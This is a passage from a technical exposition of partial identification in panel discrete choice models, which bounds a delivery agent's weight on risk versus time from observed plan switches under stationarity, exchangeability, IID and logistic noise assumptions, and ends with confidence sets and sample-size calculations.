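We now distribute the agents over the nine cells so that the cells add up to the observed choices and, as stationarity requires, each region is equally common on both occasions. One solution puts 30% of agents in the high-high cell, 30% in low-low, 20% in middle-middle, 10% in high-low and 10% in low-high. The last two cells and the middle one produce the right numbers of switchers, with 10% of agents switching from A to B and 30% (10% + 20%) from B to A. On each occasion, 40% of agents have low noise, 20% have middle noise and 40% have high noise. We then let the noise take only one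 value from each region, say −5, −4 and −3. With this noise, an agent population with w = 0.3 would produce exactly the observed data. The same percentages work for every other w below 0.5, because only the positions of the thresholds change.

This construction has no fixed effects. Agents that always pick A draw high noise twice, which stationarity permits because it allows the noise to be correlated over time. Pakes and Porter also set the fixed effects to zero in their general proof. Under stationarity alone, choice data therefore cannot distinguish a standing preference for fast plans from persistent noise.

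We can also repeat the construction separately for every combination of features, because the noise may differ between comparisons. A candidate that passes each comparison individually is therefore compatible with all of them together. Pakes and Porter point out that their result holds for any collection of feature combinations, so a researcher can calculate how much a given set of comparisons could narrow the weights, and whether a different set would narrow them more. Someone choosing which plans to offer the delivery agent could make this calculation before running the test.

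### When no noise distribution exists

At w = 0.6, the index gaps are 3.4 and 3.2, so A's gap has fallen. Middle noise now lies between −3.4 and −3.2 and leads to A on the first occasion and to B on the second. Write LH for the share of agents with low noise first and high noise second, and so on for the other cells. The observed switches and stationarity require, among other things:

- LH = 0.3, since only these agents switch from B to A
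- ML + MM + HL + HM = 0.1, since these agents switch from A to B
- LM + LH − ML − HL = 0, since low noise must be equally common on both occasions

Adding the second and third equations and subtracting the first gives LM + MM + HM = −0.2. Shares of agents cannot be negative, so these equations have no solution and w cannot be 0.6.

Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear equations, guarantees that such a contradiction exists whenever there is no solution. Every system of linear equations either has a solution in which no unknown is negative or can be combined into a single equation that non-negative numbers cannot satisfy, but never both. To combine the equations, we multiply each one by some number and add them up, choosing the numbers so that the left side has no negative coefficients and the right side is negative.

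With two options, we can write down the solution without the lemma, but the problem grows quickly as options are added. If no two index changes are equal, three options give 6 noise regions and 36 combinations, and eight options give 36 regions and 1,296 combinations. Switches against the trend also become harder to balance. Suppose plan 1 gained most, plan 2 came next and plan 0 gained least. A switch from plan 1 to plan 0 then goes against the trend, and balancing it may take two other switches, one from plan 0 to plan 2 and one from plan 2 to plan 1.

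Pakes and Porter therefore prove that a solution exists without writing it down. They consider every combination of the equations that has no negative coefficients on the left, and show that the right side is a sum of nonnegative terms if the ranking inequalities hold. No combination gives an impossible equation, so by Farkas' lemma there is a solution and hence a suitable noise distribution. The solution can then be computed in a finite number of steps.

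### Deriving the inequalities by computer

This kind of proof has to start from the right list of inequalities. If a researcher changes the assumptions about the noise or lets earlier choices affect later ones, both the list and the proof may have to change. Mbakop instead computes the list from the equations.

The algorithm first finds the noise regions for a given candidate and given features. Each region corresponds to a sequence of choices, such as B on the first occasion and A on the second, and exists if some value of the noise, repeated on every occasion, would lead to that sequence. The algorithm can check each sequence with a linear program, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints and can be solved quickly. With two occasions, it can also use a shortcut, because a region where the choice switches from one option to another exists only if the second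 option's index rose by more than the first's.

The second step expresses the choice probabilities in terms of the regions. When A's index gap is higher on the second occasion, as at w = 0.3, the table of nine cells gives

P(B, B) = LL + ML

P(B, A) = LM + LH + MM + MH

P(A, B) = HL

P(A, A) = HM + HH.

In matrix form this is p = Aq, where p lists the four choice probabilities, q lists the probabilities of the nine cells and the matrix A contains only zeros and ones. Stationarity adds the equations LM + LH = ML + HL for low noise and HL + HM = LH + MH for high noise, which together can be written as Rq = 0. The equation for middle noise follows from these two. Mbakop proves that replacing the noise distribution with a finite list of cells loses no information, because any permitted q can be spread into a continuous noise distribution that gives the same choice probabilities.

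The candidate is compatible with the data if p = Aq for some q with no negative entries and Rq = 0. The choice probabilities that meet this condition form a polytope, a shape with finitely many flat faces. Each face corresponds to an inequality, so computing every inequality means finding every face.

For this, Mbakop switches to what mathematicians call the dual problem, in which the unknowns are the coefficients of the inequalities. Any linear inequality of the kind we want has the form y·p ≤ 0, with one coefficient in y for each sequence of choices. It is valid exactly when there is a list of multipliers z, one for each stationarity equation, such that Aᵀy ≤ Rᵀz in every cell. (The superscript T means that rows and columns are swapped.) If there is such a z, then

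y·p = (Aᵀy)·q ≤ (Rᵀz)·q = z·(Rq) = 0.

The multipliers therefore amount to a proof of the inequality. For two options, the proof needs only the equation for low noise:

P(A, B) = HL ≤ HL + ML = LM + LH ≤ P(B, A).

Infinitely many inequalities are valid, but almost all of them are redundant. Multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number doesn't change an inequality's meaning, so we can require each coefficient to lie between −1 and 1. The valid lists of coefficients then form a polytope of their own, and we need only its corners, because every other point is a weighted average of corners. Some corners are redundant too. Probabilities are never negative, so when all the terms are on the left of the ≤ sign, raising a probability's coefficient makes the inequality stricter. For example, P(A, B) ≤ P(B, A) + P(B, B) has a coefficient of −1 on P(B, B), while P(A, B) ≤ P(B, A) has a coefficient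 of 0 there and is otherwise the same. The second inequality implies the first, so we can drop the first.

What remains are the undominated corners, where no coefficient can rise without another falling. Finding all of them is a multiple-objective linear program. An ordinary linear program has one quantity to maximise, whereas here every coefficient is a quantity to maximise, and the answer is the full list of best compromises. For the two-option case, Mbakop used a standard method for such problems, Benson's algorithm. It returned two lists of coefficients. One contains only zeros and gives the empty statement 0 ≤ 0. The other gives

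P(A, B) ≤ P(B, A).

So when A's index gap is higher on the second occasion, the share of agents that choose A only on the first occasion is at most the share that choose it only on the second. Adding P(A, A) to both sides gives the weak form of Manski's inequality. The computation also shows that stationarity implies no other restriction on the choices when there are two occasions.

The algorithm needs only a limited number of runs, even if features such as minutes saved vary continuously. The weights and features affect the inequalities only by determining which regions exist. With two occasions, that depends only on the order of the options' index changes under the candidate weights. With two options there are three cases, because A's gap can rise, fall or stay the same. With four options, relabeled from largest gain to smallest, there are eight cases, one for each pattern of ties. Two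 of these are the same as others with the occasions swapped, so six runs are enough.

With four options and no ties, the algorithm returned three inequalities, which are exactly the ranking inequalities of Pakes and Porter.

### Running times

Mbakop measured how long it takes to find all the inequalities for one case under stationarity. The times below are averages of ten runs on a desktop computer, with randomly drawn weights and features.

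| Options | Occasions | Benson's algorithm | Tailored method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.05 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 4 | 2 | 0.18 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
| 6 | 2 | over 1 hour | 1 second |
| 8 | 2 | over 1 hour | 13 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | over 1 hour | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 3 | over 1 hour | 439 seconds |

All known general methods for these problems can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. The tailored method is faster because it uses a property of choice models. With two occasions, every coefficient at a corner is −1, 0 or 1, and the coefficients at every undominated corner add up to the highest possible total. The method searches for a list of whole-number coefficients with this total, adds a constraint that excludes only that list, and repeats until none is left. It then deletes any inequality that the others imply. With five options and two occasions, there are fewer than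 50 such lists.

Eight options on two occasions and four options on three occasions both give 64 possible sequences of choices, but the second problem took over 30 times as long. This is probably partly because the noise regions combine in threes rather than in pairs when there are three occasions. Four options on three occasions give 20 regions and 8,000 combinations, compared with 1,296 combinations for eight options on two occasions.

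The times for three occasions also come with the caveat that Mbakop proved the special property only for two. The proof uses results about flows through networks that do not seem to extend to three, though extensive simulations suggest that the property still holds there. Researchers can test it in a given model by maximising many random whole-number combinations of the coefficients. If any maximum is not a whole number, the property fails and the tailored method is unsuitable. If every maximum is a whole number, the property probably holds, but this isn't a proof. Benson's algorithm does not need the property, but it is too slow for most of these cases.

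Stronger assumptions imply more inequalities, so computing them all can take longer. Mbakop replaced stationarity with exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the noise stays the same if the occasions are reordered. The tailored method then needed 3,182 seconds for eight options on two occasions.

### One inequality is cheap

We can find a single inequality by solving just one ordinary linear program. We choose any positive importance weights for the coefficients and maximise the weighted sum, and the solution is an undominated corner. Making sure that we have found every corner takes a long time.

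One compromise is to solve many linear programs with random importance weights. Mbakop tried this on a four-option model in which the previous choice also affects the next one. Benson's algorithm had taken about 1,800 seconds to find the model's eight inequalities. With 100 random draws, the sampling method found all eight in only 11 of 100 trials. With 500 draws it found them in 88 trials, and with 1,000 draws it found them in 99 and took about 33 seconds per trial. Nobody yet has a theory of how many draws are enough, and in a model too large for the exact method, nobody would know how many inequalities to expect.

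An incomplete list is still safe to use, because it gives an outer region and so never excludes the true weights.

An observer who only wants to test one candidate, such as w = 0.3, does not need the list. If the choice probabilities are known, one linear program for each comparison can check whether the equations for the noise regions have a solution. The list is useful when there are many candidates to test, because the same inequalities apply to every weight that ranks the index changes the same way. It also shows which shares to compare.

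### What still needs a proof by hand

Each run of the algorithm produces inequalities for only one number of options and one number of occasions. The results for four options do not carry over to five, and those for two occasions do not settle whether comparing occasions in pairs is enough when there are three. Mbakop recommends running the algorithm on small cases, proving the results by hand and using the proofs to guess the general pattern. Further runs can then test the guess. The algorithm can find inequalities that a person would be unlikely to think of. For a two-option model where the last two choices affect the next one, it took less than two seconds to produce an inequality that Mbakop found harder to verify by hand than any other in the paper.

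A direct proof can cover all cases at once. Gao and Wang (2024), in *Identification of Nonlinear Dynamic Panels under Partial Stationarity*, prove sharpness for two options and any fixed number of occasions. Like Pakes and Porter, they construct a distribution of the unobserved terms for every candidate that passes. They first match the choices on each occasion separately, then extend the construction to all occasions together. Their result also covers continuous features that respond to the noise, such as a price that a seller sets after seeing demand. Gao and Wang note that Mbakop's algorithm focuses on models in which past choices are the only features that respond to the noise, and relies on those choices taking a limited number of values.

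Pakes and Porter (2024) have since published the proof for two occasions in *Quantitative Economics*. The algorithm has not yet appeared in a journal, and Mbakop's June 2026 CV still lists it as a 2023 working paper with an invitation to revise and resubmit to the *Journal of Political Economy* (Mbakop, 2026).

### Why independent noise does not fit

Many choice models assume that, given the features and fixed effects, the noise is independent and identically distributed (IID) across occasions. This assumption is stronger than stationarity, so it should narrow the range of possible weights at least as much, but the algorithm cannot handle it. Under independence, the probability of high noise followed by low noise is the probability of high noise times the probability of low noise. Linear equations such as Rq = 0 cannot express this product of unknowns.

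The two-plan case shows what goes wrong. Suppose A's index gap is higher on the second occasion, and let an agent with a particular fixed effect pick A with probability s on the first occasion and r on the second. Then s is at most r. Under independence, the agent picks A and then B with probability s(1 − r), picks A twice with probability sr, and picks B twice with probability (1 − s)(1 − r). Since s ≤ r and 1 − r ≤ 1 − s, the square of the first probability is at most the product of the other two. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, shows that this remains true after averaging over agents with different fixed effects:

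P(A, B)² ≤ P(A, A) × P(B, B).

Suppose half the agents pick A and then B, while the other half pick B and then A. The left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0, so IID noise cannot produce these choices, whatever the fixed effects. Stationary noise can produce them if the noise goes from high to low for half the agents and from low to high for the other half.

This inequality has a curved boundary. If every agent picks A with the same probability x on both occasions, the two sides are equal, and the choice probabilities trace out a curve as x goes from 0 to 1. A finite list of linear inequalities describes a shape with flat faces, so it must either exclude some choice probabilities that IID noise can produce or allow some that IID noise cannot produce.

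Mbakop proves that the permitted choice probabilities under IID noise do not form a polytope, so no finite list of linear inequalities can describe the identified set, even if the features take only a single value. A finite list of nonlinear inequalities might still work in some models. For two options, Mbakop gives a description with infinitely many linear inequalities, one for each possible list of coefficients, and shows how to calculate the limit for each. In larger models, an observer who believes the noise is IID can get an outer region by running the algorithm under exchangeability, which IID noise always satisfies.

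## What different assumptions about the noise allow

Most of the bounds so far assume stationarity. An observer may want to assume less, because the noise might drift over time, or more, because an interval is too wide to be useful. The two-plan delivery agents show how these choices matter. Set the weight on time to 1 and let w be the weight on risk. In the first comparison, plan A's index gap changes by 1 − 2w, and 30% of the agents switch from B to A while 10% switch from A to B. In the second, the gap changes by 4w − 1. Suppose that in this second comparison 20% of the agents switch to A, 10% switch to B, half of the rest always choose A, and the other half always choose B.

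| Assumption about the noise | Values of w that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Independent of the features, but free to drift and to depend on the fixed effects | any value |
| Stationary | between 0.25 and 0.5 |
| Exchangeable | between 0.25 and 0.5 |
| Independent and identically distributed, shape unknown | between 0.25 and 0.5 |
| Independent and identically distributed, logistic | 0.31 |

From stationarity down, each assumption implies the one above it. But in this example, strengthening stationarity has no effect until the observer also assumes a shape for the noise distribution.

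### Noise that depends on the fixed effects

Stationarity lets agents with different fixed effects have different noise distributions, but it requires each agent's noise to have the same distribution on both occasions. Chesher, Rosen and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Analysis of Short Panels*, drop this requirement. In their models, agents that strongly prefer fast plans could become more erratic over time while the others become steadier.

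Their method asks which noise values could have produced an observed sequence of choices, given a suitable fixed effect. An agent that picks B and then A must have v₁ + c + u₁ ≤ 0 and v₂ + c + u₂ ≥ 0, where v is the index gap, c the gap in fixed effects and u the gap in noise. Subtracting removes c and leaves

u₂ − u₁ ≥ −(v₂ − v₁).

The share of agents that switch from B to A therefore cannot exceed the probability that the noise changes by at least this much. Switches from A to B give the same condition with the inequality reversed. As before, only the agents that switch are informative.

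These conditions rule out little unless we also restrict the noise. In most of their examples, Chesher and colleagues assume that the noise is independent of the features, so the noise change has the same distribution in every comparison. That is still not enough for the data above, because if the noise gap jumped far towards A for half the agents and far towards B for the other half, up to 50% could switch in either direction, whatever the value of w.

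If more agents switched, the data would put a bound on w. Suppose 70% of agents switched to A in the first comparison and 40% switched to B in the second. Switching to A requires a noise change of at least −(1 − 2w), and switching to B requires one of at most −(4w − 1). Since 70% and 40% add up to more than 100%, these two ranges must overlap, which requires w to be below 1/3.

Gao and Wang point out that neither stationarity nor independence from the features implies the other. Stationarity allows the noise distribution to differ for every combination of features, while independence allows it to differ on every occasion. The more recent *Projection Solution to the Incidental Parameter Problem* shows that the same method works with other restrictions, such as those on the noise's quantiles or its correlation with the features.

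The usual proof that the exact weights can be recovered under logistic noise also assumes that the noise is independent of the fixed effects. Chesher and colleagues leave the link between the two open, so they cannot use this proof even for an observer who knows that the noise is logistic.

### Noise that grows with the features

Stationarity fails if the agent becomes more erratic when the stakes rise. Suppose that there are no fixed effects and the true w is 0.25. On the first occasion, plan A saves 1 minute more than plan B and avoids 2 units less risk. On the second, both differences double. A's index gap rises from 0.5 to 1, but the scale of the logistic noise rises from 1 to 4. A's choice share is then

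1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62 on the first occasion and 1/(1 + e^(−1/4)) ≈ 0.56 on the second.

An observer who assumes stationarity would conclude from the falling share that the gap fell. The gap changed by 1 − 2w, so the observer would put w above 0.5 and exclude the true value. The share depends on the gap divided by the noise scale, so the inferred inequality is reversed whenever the scale more than doubles.

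The simpler rule for noise with median zero gives the correct answer here. Both shares are above one half, so both gaps are positive and w is below 0.5. But that rule works only without fixed effects, so an observer who suspects both standing preferences and noise that grows with the stakes cannot rely on either method.

Stationarity does allow what Mbakop calls limited heteroskedasticity, in which the spread of the noise can depend on the features of both occasions together but must be the same on each. If the prospect of one high-stakes choice raised the noise scale to 4 on both days, the shares would be 0.53 and 0.56, a change in the right direction. Assuming that the noise is independent of the features would not solve the original problem, because that assumption is also false there.

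### Fixed effects that do not simply add to the index

The models so far add the fixed effect to the index. *Robust Semiparametric Estimation in Panel Multinomial Choice Models* (Gao and Li, 2020) keeps a form of stationarity but lets the fixed effect, the noise and the index combine in any way, as long as an option becomes more valuable when its index rises. One agent might respond strongly to a rise in the index and another hardly at all, but the relative weights w must be the same for both.

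If we don't assume that the noise is added to each option's index, we can no longer compare the gains of different options. A gain of 1 in one plan's index may matter less to an agent than a gain of 0.6 in another's. We can still apply a more cautious rule, which is that if an option's share rises, either its own index rose or at least one rival's index fell.

In the earlier example with three plans, the index changes were 0, 2w and 1, and plan 1's share rose from 0.30 to 0.40. If w were zero or negative, plan 1 would have become no better and its rivals no worse, so its share could not have risen. Therefore w must be positive. The ranking inequalities gave the tighter bound w > 0.5 from the same data because they assume that fixed effects add to the index.

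This caution may be worthwhile for some data. Gao and Li applied their method to US popcorn sales and found that in-store displays raise sales both directly and by making shoppers less sensitive to price. They argue that methods that assume addition miss the second effect because managers tend to promote the products whose buyers are most sensitive to price. Promotion would then appear to increase price sensitivity even if it reduced it. The bathroom tissue estimates described earlier, which assume addition, fit this argument, although the products and promotions differ.

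The rule does not help with noise that grows with the stakes, because Gao and Li's model requires that a higher index make an option more valuable at every value of the noise.

### Exchangeable and independent noise

Under exchangeability, any series of noise values is equally likely in every order. With two plans and two occasions, this assumption rules out no more reward weights than stationarity does. The noise distribution constructed earlier for w = 0.3 has this symmetry, since 10% of agents go from high noise to low and 10% from low to high.

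With more options, exchangeability restricts the individual switches as well as the total shares. For four options with no ties, Mbakop's algorithm returned 13 inequalities under exchangeability, compared with 3 under stationarity. Mbakop then proved a general version of the exchangeability inequalities for any number of options. Computations for up to eight options suggest that this version includes every restriction exchangeability implies for two occasions.

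Suppose plans 0, 1 and 2 again have index changes of 0, 2w and 1. This time, 10% of agents move from plan 0 to plan 2, 5% from plan 2 to plan 1 and 5% from plan 1 to plan 0, and the rest do not switch. Plan 2 gains five percentage points, plan 0 loses five and plan 1 stays the same. Every value of w satisfies the ranking inequalities for these changes in shares, so stationarity alone gives no bound on w.

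If w is 0.5 or more, no plan gained more than plan 1 and none gained less than plan 0. Suppose an agent's first noise value led it to plan 1 and its second led it to plan 0. Reversing the two values would take the agent from plan 0 to plan 1, because the second value would also have led to plan 0 before its rivals improved, and the first would also lead to plan 1 after it improved. Exchangeability makes both orders equally likely, so at least as many agents must move from 0 to 1 as from 1 to 0. In these data nobody moves from 0 to 1, so w is below 0.5. The same argument for plans 2 and 1 rules out zero and negative values. Exchangeability therefore puts w between 0 and 0.5, whereas stationarity gave no bound.

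The IID assumption also excludes persistence in the noise. If an agent keeps choosing the same plan, the features or the fixed effect must account for it. For the two-plan agents, the assumption still doesn't narrow the interval if the shape of the noise can differ between comparisons. Mbakop's analysis implies that, with two plans, the set of choice probabilities that IID noise can produce depends only on whether A's index gap rises, falls or stays the same. Every w between 0.25 and 0.5 implies a rise in both comparisons, so data consistent with one of these values are consistent with all of them.

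### Logistic noise and the conditional likelihood

If IID noise is also logistic, and independent of the features and the fixed effects, the size of the switches becomes informative. The odds of picking A, meaning the probability of A divided by the probability of B, are then e^(v + c). For an agent with fixed effect c,

P(B, then A) / P(A, then B) = e^(v₂ + c) / e^(v₁ + c) = e^(v₂ − v₁).

The fixed effect cancels, so the ratio is the same for every agent and also for the whole group. In the first comparison, the ratio of switchers is 30 to 10, which gives v₂ − v₁ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. In the second it is 20 to 10, which gives ln 2 ≈ 0.69. These changes are in units of the noise, so let s be the weight on time in those units. Then

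s(1 − 2w) = 1.10 and s(4w − 1) = 0.69,

and the solution is w ≈ 0.31 and s ≈ 2.9.

Georg Rasch used this cancellation in 1960, and Chamberlain extended it to several options in 1980. The resulting method, called conditional likelihood, uses only the order in which an agent made its choices, given how many times it chose each option. It finds the weights that make the observed orders most probable.

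The ratio of agents who switch to A to agents who switch away from it is independent of their fixed effects only when the noise is logistic. Suppose A's index gap rises from 0 to 1. With standard normal noise, the ratio is 5.3 for agents with no fixed effect and 17.2 for agents with a fixed effect of 2 in favour of A, whereas with logistic noise it is 2.7 for both. Under normal noise, the ratio for the whole group therefore depends on the mix of fixed effects, which the observer does not know.

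### When the data give a single value

Chamberlain's 2010 theorem generalizes this observation. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Mugnier (2020) restate it with all its conditions in *Fixed Effects Binary Choice Models with Three or More Periods*. The theorem assumes two occasions, bounded features, and IID noise with a known distribution that does not depend on the features or fixed effects. It also assumes that one feature marks the second occasion, so that all agents may shift towards A or B by some unknown amount. If the noise is not logistic, then for some true weights and some mix of fixed effects, even unlimited data cannot distinguish the true weights from a whole region of others. In such cases, the data may not determine relative weights such as w.

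The proof examines when a relationship between the probabilities of the four possible sequences of choices can hold for every fixed effect. As the fixed effect becomes extreme, the two sequences without a switch drop out of the relationship. The ratio of the odds at two index gaps must then be the same wherever the pair of gaps lies. Only exponential odds satisfy this, so the noise must be logistic.

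The feature that marks the second occasion matters because its effect can outweigh that of changes in the plans. Suppose that all agents shift towards A by the equivalent of ten minutes, while changes in the plans can move the gap by at most five minutes. The gap then rises in every comparison, whatever w is, so the direction of the change gives no information about w.

Manski's 1987 approach avoids this problem by requiring wide variation in how the features change between occasions. Roughly, the change in at least one feature must be able to take any value, however large, so that it can outweigh the shift. If the observer knows that there is no common shift, even bounded features can be enough, provided that the comparisons cover every rate of exchange between minutes and risk and the noise can take any value. But Davezies and colleagues note that Chamberlain's proof still implies in this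 case that, unless the noise is logistic, no well-behaved estimator of the weights can have an error that shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of agents.

The theorem covers only two occasions, and Davezies and colleagues show that it does not extend to three. With more occasions, exact answers are possible for a larger family of distributions, whose odds are a sum of exponentials:

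F(x)/(1 − F(x)) = m₁e^(λ₁x) + m₂e^(λ₂x) + …

The family also includes the mirror images of these distributions. The observer must know the exponents λ, but not the multipliers m, and needs one more occasion than there are terms. For two terms and three occasions, Davezies and colleagues use the agents that chose A exactly once to derive an equation in which the fixed effects cancel. If the features vary continuously and their ranges overlap on at least two occasions, the equation determines all relative weights exactly and leaves at most two possible values for the overall scale.

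This relaxes the logistic assumption without removing it. The noise can be skewed, for example, and the family of allowed noise distributions grows with the number of occasions. But the observer still needs to know the exponents, and even with many occasions the family cannot approximate every shape of noise.

### Choices that depend on earlier choices

A delivery agent with a memory may favour the plan it used the day before. Such a habit makes the agent repeat its choices, but so does a fixed effect, which is a standing preference for a particular plan. If something makes the agent switch plans, an agent with a habit will stay with the new plan, while one with a standing preference will tend to go back.

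Khan, Ponomareva and Tamer (2023), in *Identification of dynamic binary response models*, study an agent that picks A when

vₜ + γYₜ₋₁ + c + uₜ ≥ 0.

Here Yₜ₋₁ is 1 if the agent picked A on the previous occasion and 0 otherwise, so γ is the bonus A gets for having been chosen last time. Ordinary stationarity cannot hold given past choices, because if the agent picked A last time, the noise then probably favoured A, and there is no reason to expect the same of the noise this time. Khan and colleagues therefore assume stationarity given only the features that do not respond to the noise, an assumption Gao and Wang call partial stationarity.

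This is enough to bound the value of a habit. Suppose that all the agents had just used plan B. On the first occasion, half of them pick A. On the second, A saves two minutes less, but 60% pick it. No agent had the habit bonus γ on the first occasion, so the gap was v₁. On the second, the gap was v₁ − 2 for some agents and v₁ − 2 + γ for the others. If γ were 2 or less, neither gap would exceed v₁ and A's share could not have risen, so the habit must be worth more than two minutes.

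Khan and colleagues derived the full set of inequalities and proved that they give sharp bounds for any number of occasions. Their method requires observing the choice made before the first occasion. *The Projection Solution to the Incidental Parameter Problem* instead treats that choice, when it is missing, as another unknown property of the agent and considers every value it could have. In the habit example, values of γ below −2 would be possible again if the earlier choices were unknown, because the agents might dislike repeating themselves and might all have just used A.

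Pakes, Porter, Shepard and Calder-Wang studied health insurance plans, where people may stay because they like their plan or because switching is a nuisance. Mbakop explains that their assumptions amount to noise that is IID given the fixed effects and independent of the features and the initial choice. Under these assumptions, people who choose a plan tend to be those who like it. Suppose that half the population chooses a plan with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3, so 60% choose it overall. Three quarters of those who chose it come from the first half. If nothing changed, 75% of everyone who chose it would choose it again.

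Therefore, if the plan has improved for its members at least as much as every alternative, counting the switching cost, the repeat share must be at least as high as the original share. If the plan becomes more expensive and only half of its members stay, the switching cost can't be large enough to make up for the higher price. The same inequality applies to groups of plans.

Mbakop found that these bounds are not sharp. Stationarity given the features, the fixed effects and the initial choice is a weaker assumption than those of the health plan model, so every inequality it implies also holds in that model. Some of these inequalities exclude candidates that the original ones allow, and vice versa, so an observer who accepts the stronger assumptions should use both sets. Even together they may leave an outer region, because no finite list of linear inequalities can describe everything that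 IID noise implies.

Logistic noise again makes exact equations possible, though they are harder to find. Conditional likelihood generally fails when choices depend on both earlier choices and changing features. Honoré and Kyriazidou (2000) solved this by comparing only agents whose features were the same on certain occasions, which made estimation less accurate. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2026) gives equations that need no such matching and work for any number of options.

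Dano and colleagues compare the model with an artificial version that shifts the outcomes cyclically across occasions. The fixed effects contribute the same total to a set of choices in any order, so the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a given sequence doesn't depend on the fixed effects. Comparing two such ratios gives an equation that contains only the weights and the habit terms. The method needs at least three occasions after the initial choice. They prove that the equations determine the weights under certain conditions in a leading case, and they apply the method to households' soft drink purchases.

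The main restriction is the independence of irrelevant alternatives: given an agent's fixed effects and last choice, the odds of choosing one plan over another cannot depend on which other plans are available. A delivery agent would violate this if adding a second, nearly identical fast plan drew choices mainly from the existing fast plan rather than the safe one.

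## Bounds from finite data and what they can decide

The bounds so far depend on exact choice shares. With a finite number of choices, an observer has only estimates of those shares, and chance can make a share appear to fall when it truly rose. Suppose there are ten independent comparisons, each with a 10% chance of such a reversal. An observer who treated the estimates as exact would exclude the true weights about 65% of the time, because a single reversal is enough to exclude them. We need a rule that excludes candidate weights only if their violations are too large to be due to chance.

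### Testing each candidate

*Inference Based on Conditional Moment Inequalities* (Andrews and Shi, 2013) provides such a rule. For each candidate, it measures how badly the data violate the candidate's inequalities, and it keeps the candidate unless the violation is larger than sampling error would normally produce. The remaining candidates form a confidence set. In large samples, a 95% confidence set contains the true weights at least 95% of the time.

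In our example, the observer has 100 agents in each of the two comparisons that put the delivery agent's weight on risk, w, between 0.25 and 0.5. In the first, 30 agents switch to plan A and 10 switch away, so A's share rises by 0.20, with a standard error of 0.06. In the second, 20 switch to A and 10 switch away, so the share rises by 0.10, with a standard error of 0.054. A candidate value of w violates an inequality if it implies that A's share could not have risen. For each violated inequality, we divide the rise by its standard error and square the result, then add up the squares. Inequalities that hold add zero, no matter how large the margin.

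| Candidate w | Violation in first comparison | Violation in second comparison | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | none | 1.86 standard errors | 3.4 |
| between 0.25 and 0.5 | none | none | 0 |
| above 0.5 | 3.33 standard errors | none | 11.1 |

The observer then needs a critical value, the largest sum that chance would plausibly produce if the candidate were true. The bootstrap estimates this value by repeatedly drawing 100 agents from the observed 100, with replacement, and recording how far each average deviates from its value in the original sample. These deviations approximate sampling error. The bootstrap converts each set of deviations into a sum of squared violations, and the 95th percentile of these sums is the critical value.

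The critical value also depends on how much room the true inequalities have. If both only just hold, chance can easily make either one look violated, and the critical value in this example is about 4.2. If one holds with plenty of room, chance will rarely make it look violated, so only the other matters and the critical value falls to about 2.7. Andrews and Shi use the data to judge which inequalities have room, a step called generalized moment selection. For candidates below 0.25, the first inequality holds by more than three standard errors, so we can ignore it and use the critical value of 2.7. Since 3.4 exceeds this, the test rejects these candidates. They would have stayed in the set with the more cautious value of 4.2.

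The confidence set therefore runs from 0.25 to 0.5, as it would with exact shares. With 50 agents per comparison and the same shares, the two sums would be 1.7 and 5.6. The test would still reject values above 0.5 but no longer those below 0.25, so the set would have no lower bound and would include negative weights, which describe an agent that likes risk.

### Instruments

In this example, 100 agents faced the same features. When features vary continuously, hardly any two agents do, and we cannot estimate a separate share for every combination. Andrews and Shi solve this with instruments, which are functions of the features that determine how much each observation counts in an average. The simplest instrument equals 1 if the features fall inside a certain box and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the box turns a conditional inequality, which must hold at every combination of features, into an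 unconditional one that we can test with a sample. Instruments must be non-negative because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

A large box contains many observations, but averaging over it can hide violations. Suppose that for some candidate, shares move by 0.15 in the predicted direction in half the box and by 0.10 in the wrong direction in the other half. The average is 0.025 in the predicted direction, so the candidate passes. Splitting the box in two would reveal the violation, but each half would contain half as many observations.

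Andrews and Shi use boxes of many sizes at once. One version rescales every feature to lie between 0 and 1, then cuts each axis into two equal parts, then four, then six, and so on. The test statistic is a weighted average of the sums of squared violations over all the boxes. They prove that, as the sample grows, the chance of keeping any given candidate outside the identified set goes to zero. A fixed list of boxes does not have this guarantee and may leave a noticeably larger set.

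As the boxes get smaller, there is soon too little data to fill them. With two plans, two features per plan and two occasions, there are eight numbers to condition on. Cutting each axis in half produces 256 boxes, and cutting each into four produces 65,536. Andrews and Shi expect their tests to lose power as the number of features grows, and they advise using simpler instruments when there are many.

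Computing time also grows quickly with the number of weights. In one of their simulations a test took 0.2 seconds, so checking 200 values of a single weight would take 40 seconds. Checking every combination of 200 values for each of three weights would take about 18 days. *Inference for Linear Conditional Moment Inequalities* (Andrews, Roth and Pakes, 2019) shows how to avoid much of this work when the inequalities are linear in the weights that the observer is not interested in. The ranking inequalities for three or more options are not linear in those weights.

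With several weights, the joint confidence set can also make any one of them look more uncertain than it is. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), intervals designed for one quantity at a time were shorter than those derived from the Andrews and Shi set, even though the single-quantity intervals used only a fixed number of inequalities.

In simulations of a model unrelated to choice, Andrews and Shi's 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time with 100, 250 and 500 observations. One rival method's coverage fell to 89% in its worst case with 100 observations.

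A confidence set can be wide because there are too few choices or because those choices could never have settled the question. Andrews and Shi therefore recommend also reporting an estimate of the identified set. The set of candidates that violate nothing in the sample tends to be too small, for the same reason that ten noisy comparisons often exclude the truth. They instead use a 50% confidence set, which in large samples contains any given point of the identified set at least half the time. If the 50% and 95% sets are almost the same, collecting more choices of the same kind will not help much.

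### How many choices it takes

A small change in share takes far more data to detect than a large one. If the choices are independent and there are n on each occasion, the standard error of the difference between two shares p and q is

√[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n].

For proportions of 0.50 and 0.52, the difference of 0.02 equals 1.96 standard errors when n = 0.4996 × (1.96/0.02)², or about 4,800 choices on each occasion.

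| Shares to tell apart | Independent choices needed on each occasion |
|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.70 | 44 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 190 |
| 0.50 and 0.52 | 4,800 |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 19,200 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because with 4,800 choices the observed difference will fall short of 1.96 standard errors about half the time. An observer needs about 9,800 choices for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.50 to 0.52.

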